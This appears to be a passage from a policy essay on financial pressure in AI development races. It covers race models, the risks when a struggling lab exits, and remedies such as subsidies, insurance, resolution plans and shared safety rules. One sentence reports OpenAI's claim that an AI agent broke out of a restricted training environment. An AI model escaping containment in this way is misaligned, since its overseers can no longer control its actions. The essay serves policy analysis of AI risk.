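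Gan attributes the difference to two forces. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the shared hazard, since each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

There are three laboratories (N = 3), the discount rate is 0.25% a month (r), and the prize is half of what they have at stake (π = 0.5). A one-month head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 7.5% (κ). The first term is therefore 0.75% and the second 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3%. A common rule would require a reduction of only 0.25%.

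Gan separates the forces by removing them one at a time. If a lottery decides who gets the prize, there is no contest, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%. Measured this way, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. Gan also tries the reverse order, first keeping the contest but making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research. The chance of disaster then falls to 33%, leaving 27 points, or 39%, for the contest. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%.

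The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore does not predict that a race would take 18 months. It does produce the 69 months, but that figure depends heavily on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. If safety knowledge never improved, even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

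In Gan's model, no laboratory runs out of resources, and the number of competitors stays the same throughout a race. A race between two laboratories would take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of disaster, while a race between four would take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance.

No laboratory leaves the race in the model, but in the closest case, one of the three slows almost to a halt. The other two then reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. With three laboratories, however, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize were worth less than three times what each laboratory would keep without it.

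### Danger before and after an exit

In none of these models can a firm be forced out of the race. Even in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where resources are limited, each firm makes a single decision at the start, so it cannot run out of money partway through.

Together, the models and the theory of the runway suggest that the danger may rise before a firm leaves the race, because a firm with little money and little else to lose has more reason to skip tests. The danger may fall afterwards, when fewer firms remain and each is richer. This is an inference that nobody has proved in a single model.

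Suppose three laboratories each contribute 2 percentage points to a 6% yearly risk of disaster. In the year before it runs out of money, one laboratory skips its tests and contributes 6 points, raising the total to 10%. After it leaves, the total falls to 4%. If it had stayed solvent and careful, the total would have remained 6%. Its failure therefore adds 4 points of risk in its last year and removes 2 points in each later year, so it makes the race safer overall only if the race lasts more than two years after the exit. If the two survivors also slowed down and contributed 1 point each, the added risk would be offset after one year.

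If a laboratory drops out near the end of the race, it could be too late to help. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress towards the final system, and racing laboratories complete that half in about three months.

Whether the survivors become more careful depends partly on how they pay for research. With fewer rivals, a firm spends less on speed if it pays as it goes, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race, but more if it pays the full cost at the start, as in Loury's.

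*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), which uses the Manhattan Project and its German counterpart as an example, raises a further doubt. In its model, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. An exit would therefore make the remaining competitors more reckless, at least while two or more were left. It also matters a great deal who leaves, because the most reckless player determines how much risk the whole group can end up taking. If the firm that runs out of money is the one that spent most on safety, the remaining firms will be less careful on average.

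The survivors may also inherit the failed firm's chips and staff. In the simplified version of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the chance of doom falls from 27.3% to 26.3% when five firms with few resources become four. If the four also share the fifth firm's resources, it falls only to 26.5%, because four firms are still above the cutoff. When three firms become two, it falls from 25.0% to 23.2%, or to 22.7% if the two share the third firm's resources. Inheriting resources therefore makes the survivors slightly safer only when few of them are left.

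The danger from a firm's AI may also continue after the firm fails. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a system that is ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause. A bankrupt developer's models could stay in use after the people who monitored them had left.

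## Measures to keep failing competitors from taking dangerous risks

In the earlier example, a firm with one year of money left competes for a $20 billion prize against a better-funded rival. It will skip half a year of safety tests unless skipping them has at least a 50% chance of causing an accident that ends its race. Governments, investors and rivals could all lower that figure. If the firm burns $2 billion a year, the same formula gives these results:

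| Measure | Accident risk above which the firm runs the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | none |
| The rival has to pause too | 46% | half a year's delay for the rival |
| The firm will receive $2 billion if it loses without causing an accident | 27% | $2 billion if it loses |
| Investors add a $4 billion reserve, which an accident would wipe out | 20% | $4 billion tied up |
| A rescuer adds three years of money | 14% | up to $6 billion |
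| Somebody pays the firm's costs during the tests | 7% | $1 billion |

Paying for a poor firm's tests is the most cost-effective measure, because testing hurts such a firm mainly by using up its cash. The payer would have to check that the firm ran the tests. If the firm would have run them anyway, the payment only keeps it in the race for another half a year.

### Rescues and loan guarantees

A rescue makes a desperate firm more careful by giving it a future to protect. It may also cost the rescuer nothing. Lockheed, for example, repaid the loans that the American government guaranteed in 1971, so taxpayers did not have to cover them.

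A rescue can backfire if the owners also expect help after an accident. If the chance of that help is even, the firm in the table runs the tests only when the accident risk is above 27%, instead of 14%. If help is certain, it never runs them. A government could promise to rescue firms that run short of money but not firms that cause accidents. It might struggle to keep that promise if hospitals and banks relied on the firm's models.

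The government could instead keep the firm running after an accident but leave its shareholders with nothing. It shouldn't wipe out shareholders in every rescue, however, because owners who lose everything when the money runs out have no stake in the firm's future, and so less reason to avoid dangerous risks.

A rescue also keeps another competitor in the race, which increases the danger in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. According to UChicago Harris, they favour combining support with limits on the number of developers. They also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because private developers would respond by slowing down. That depends on the public project staying slow, which might be hard for a government that feared falling behind another country.

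### Cheaper computing

A government could also help a developer by paying for part of its computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of computing affects safety. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. If it uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety, it produces

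p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

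Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster to double the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 88.3%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Even when developers can change how they divide their computing, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a tax on computing could make the race safer or more dangerous.

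In the model, a very large subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can spend on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the rivals are still close enough to race. The result depends on the assumption that developers care only about winning. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might keep rushing even when its rivals could no longer compete.

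Jensen and colleagues think safety probably becomes much harder as performance improves. In that case, helping a weaker developer catch up leads both developers to cut corners on safety. This is a serious objection to rescuing a firm that is behind and short of money. Subsidising the more productive developer can be safer, but if θ is high enough, the best policy is to subsidise neither.

A government that subsidises the more careful developer can make a race less safe. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which correctly judges how much work safety takes while the other underestimates it. Subsidising the careful one often reduces safety if the other is only somewhat overconfident, but it is safer if the other is wildly overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster.

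Their explanation applies to developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A subsidy to one developer puts pressure on the other, and a careful developer won't give up as much safety to keep up. It can therefore be safer to subsidise the less careful developer, so that the pressure falls on the more careful one.

Jensen and colleagues tested these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race, so it leaves out the danger that subsidising one firm may bring its rival closer to running out of money and give that rival less reason to be careful.

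### Capital and insurance

A minimum capital rule forces a firm to keep money that it would lose in an accident. The $4 billion reserve in the table makes a firm more careful because investors supply it. A firm that has to set aside its own cash may become no more careful. Suppose it has $8 billion, enough for four years, and a regulator orders it to leave half untouched. It now has $4 billion more to lose, but only enough spending money for two years. Without the rule, it runs the tests when the accident risk is above 13.7%. With the rule, that threshold is 13.5%, almost the same, while its chance of winning falls from 35% to 23%.

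The reserve would still be available to compensate victims. But a regulator that wants the reserve to change behaviour should require it while investors are eager, as they were when Anthropic sold its shares, rather than after a firm has started to struggle.

Compulsory insurance can make a firm careful without tying up as much money, if the premium depends on how safe the firm is. The earlier firm has only $10 billion to lose from an accident that would do $100 billion of harm, so it spends too little on safety and the chance of an accident is 10%. Suppose the law makes it buy $20 billion of cover. If the insurer can see the firm's safety work and charges accordingly, the firm behaves as if it had $30 billion to lose, and the chance of an accident falls to 3.3%. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, the chance stays at 10%. For a smaller accident that the policy covered in full,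 a fixed premium would remove the firm's financial reason to be careful.

Insurers would struggle to set the right premium because they have few AI accidents to learn from. A firm running out of cash might not be able to afford even a fair premium of about $0.7 billion, and if it stopped paying, its cover would lapse when its owners had the least to lose.

Insurance can also cover only limited losses. Each American nuclear plant has about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators share the bill up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor each other's safety. But $16 billion would cover less than a sixth of the cost of the accident in the example, and no policy can compensate anyone for human extinction.

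### Mergers and the promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

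OpenAI's promise would remove the reason to hurry when hurrying is most dangerous, and it would require nothing of OpenAI until it was triggered. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also let OpenAI decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and a company that badly wanted to stay in the race could usually find something wrong with its rival.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI removed when it restructured in 2025. According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.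 This commitment is weaker because OpenAI can cooperate in this way while it keeps competing.

A merger gives a trailing firm a commercial reason to stop. If the firm in the table knows that it will get $2 billion for losing safely, it has more to lose from an accident and less to gain from winning. But new firms may enter the race hoping that a richer one will buy them. Competition authorities may also object to a deal that leaves fewer developers.

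Jensen and colleagues cite Stafford and Trager (2022), who found that a leader can gain by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, as long as the two are not too close. But in Liu's model, a follower gambles while it is close to the leader and quits once it is far behind. Leaders may therefore be most willing to make deals with distant followers, which would quit even without a deal.

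### Planning for the end of a developer

The largest American banks have to prepare plans for their own orderly failure. A similar plan for an AI developer would specify in advance who gets its models, staff and chips.

The models matter most. In a bankruptcy, whoever runs the sale normally tries to get the best price for creditors, and the highest bidder may be the least careful. A plan could require the developer to delete its most dangerous models or transfer them only to an organisation with adequate safeguards. Simply selling them can undo the benefit of the exit, as in the earlier example of a buyer continuing the failed firm's research.

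A plan could pay the people who monitor the models to stay for a few months, though nobody can assign them to a new employer. Without that pay, they may leave at once, as most of Inflection's staff did when Microsoft hired them. Chips are harder to control, since lenders or landlords often have the right to take them back and rent them to somebody else.

Such a plan need not be expensive. A firm that burns $2 billion a year could set aside $250 million for its closure and lose only about six weeks of runway. The bigger risk is that the plan will frighten investors. If it takes effect when six months of cash remain, investors who hear about it may refuse to fund the next round, each expecting the others to do the same. A confidential warning to a regulator would make this less likely, though a public company might have to tell its shareholders too.

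### Rules for every developer

A rule that applies to every firm keeps rivals from gaining ground while a careful firm runs its tests. This helps a rich firm more than a poor one, because the cash a poor firm uses up during testing matters more to it than a rival's head start. But if someone also pays the poor firm's costs during testing, the tests don't reduce its chance of winning.

The main shared commitments in the United States are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which at first had no deadlines. In December they agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027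 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

The Accord requires very little of these companies, and it does little about either kind of pressure. It sets no deadline for the audits, so a company that wants to beat its rivals can hire an auditor and release its model without waiting for the results. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays them. The six signers are all rich or have raised huge sums, so the Accord doesn't cover the small developers most likely to run out of money.

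On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed stricter rules in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. It says it paused work on its strongest models in September because one of its AI agents had broken out of a restricted training environment, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost".

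In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without a penalty, a firm with a year of money left would have little reason to obey.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always narrowed the next word down to eight equally likely options would have a perplexity of eight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores and acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Investors could use such scores in the same way, and a poor one might make a developer that is already struggling to raise money run out sooner.

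Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the score doesn't measure. This later stage of training teaches models to solve problems.

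In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time about half as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading developers, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that leading developers may differ, especially if a limit left them with no other way to improve.

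*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a different kind of limit, on the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable. This might help a developer that is short of money. In the paper's example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing then serves customers. Suppose a firm spends $2 billion a year more than it takes in. If it moves $1 billion worth of computing a year from research to customers who pay what the computing costs, the shortfall halves and the firm's money lasts twice as long.

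This could backfire if every developer sold its spare computing at once. Prices would fall, as they did for memory chips, and the weakest firm could end up no better off. The limit would also need careful checking. Dean and Larsen think their basic method, in which companies log what their chips do, is too easy to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's principles for legislation include risk assessments, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law could bind developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement, but only within its jurisdiction.

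### When rules push weaker firms out

The strongest objection to all such rules is that much of their cost doesn't depend on a developer's size. If auditors, evaluators and security cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A start-up that burns $500 million a year would burn 40% more, so a year's cash would last less than nine months.

Under the formula behind the table, a firm with so little time left will run half a year of tests only if the accident risk is above 70%, instead of 50%. The rule would make the firm less willing to do any testing it could avoid. Threatening it with a fine would not help much, because a firm that expects to go bankrupt doesn't expect to pay.

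Rich developers might even support such rules to hurt poorer rivals. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a developer can also want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Safety may improve in the long run when weaker firms leave, if fewer competitors means less pressure, but the danger is in the months before they go. A government can reduce this danger by announcing the rules well in advance. A start-up that sees it won't be able to afford them can then leave or find a buyer while it still has cash.

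Exempting small firms would avoid the extra cost but also exempt some of the developers with the least to lose from an accident. A safer option would be to apply the same tests to everyone and charge developers in proportion to their spending on computing. A start-up that spends $500 million on computing would pay about 1% of a bill shared with a developer that spends $50 billion.
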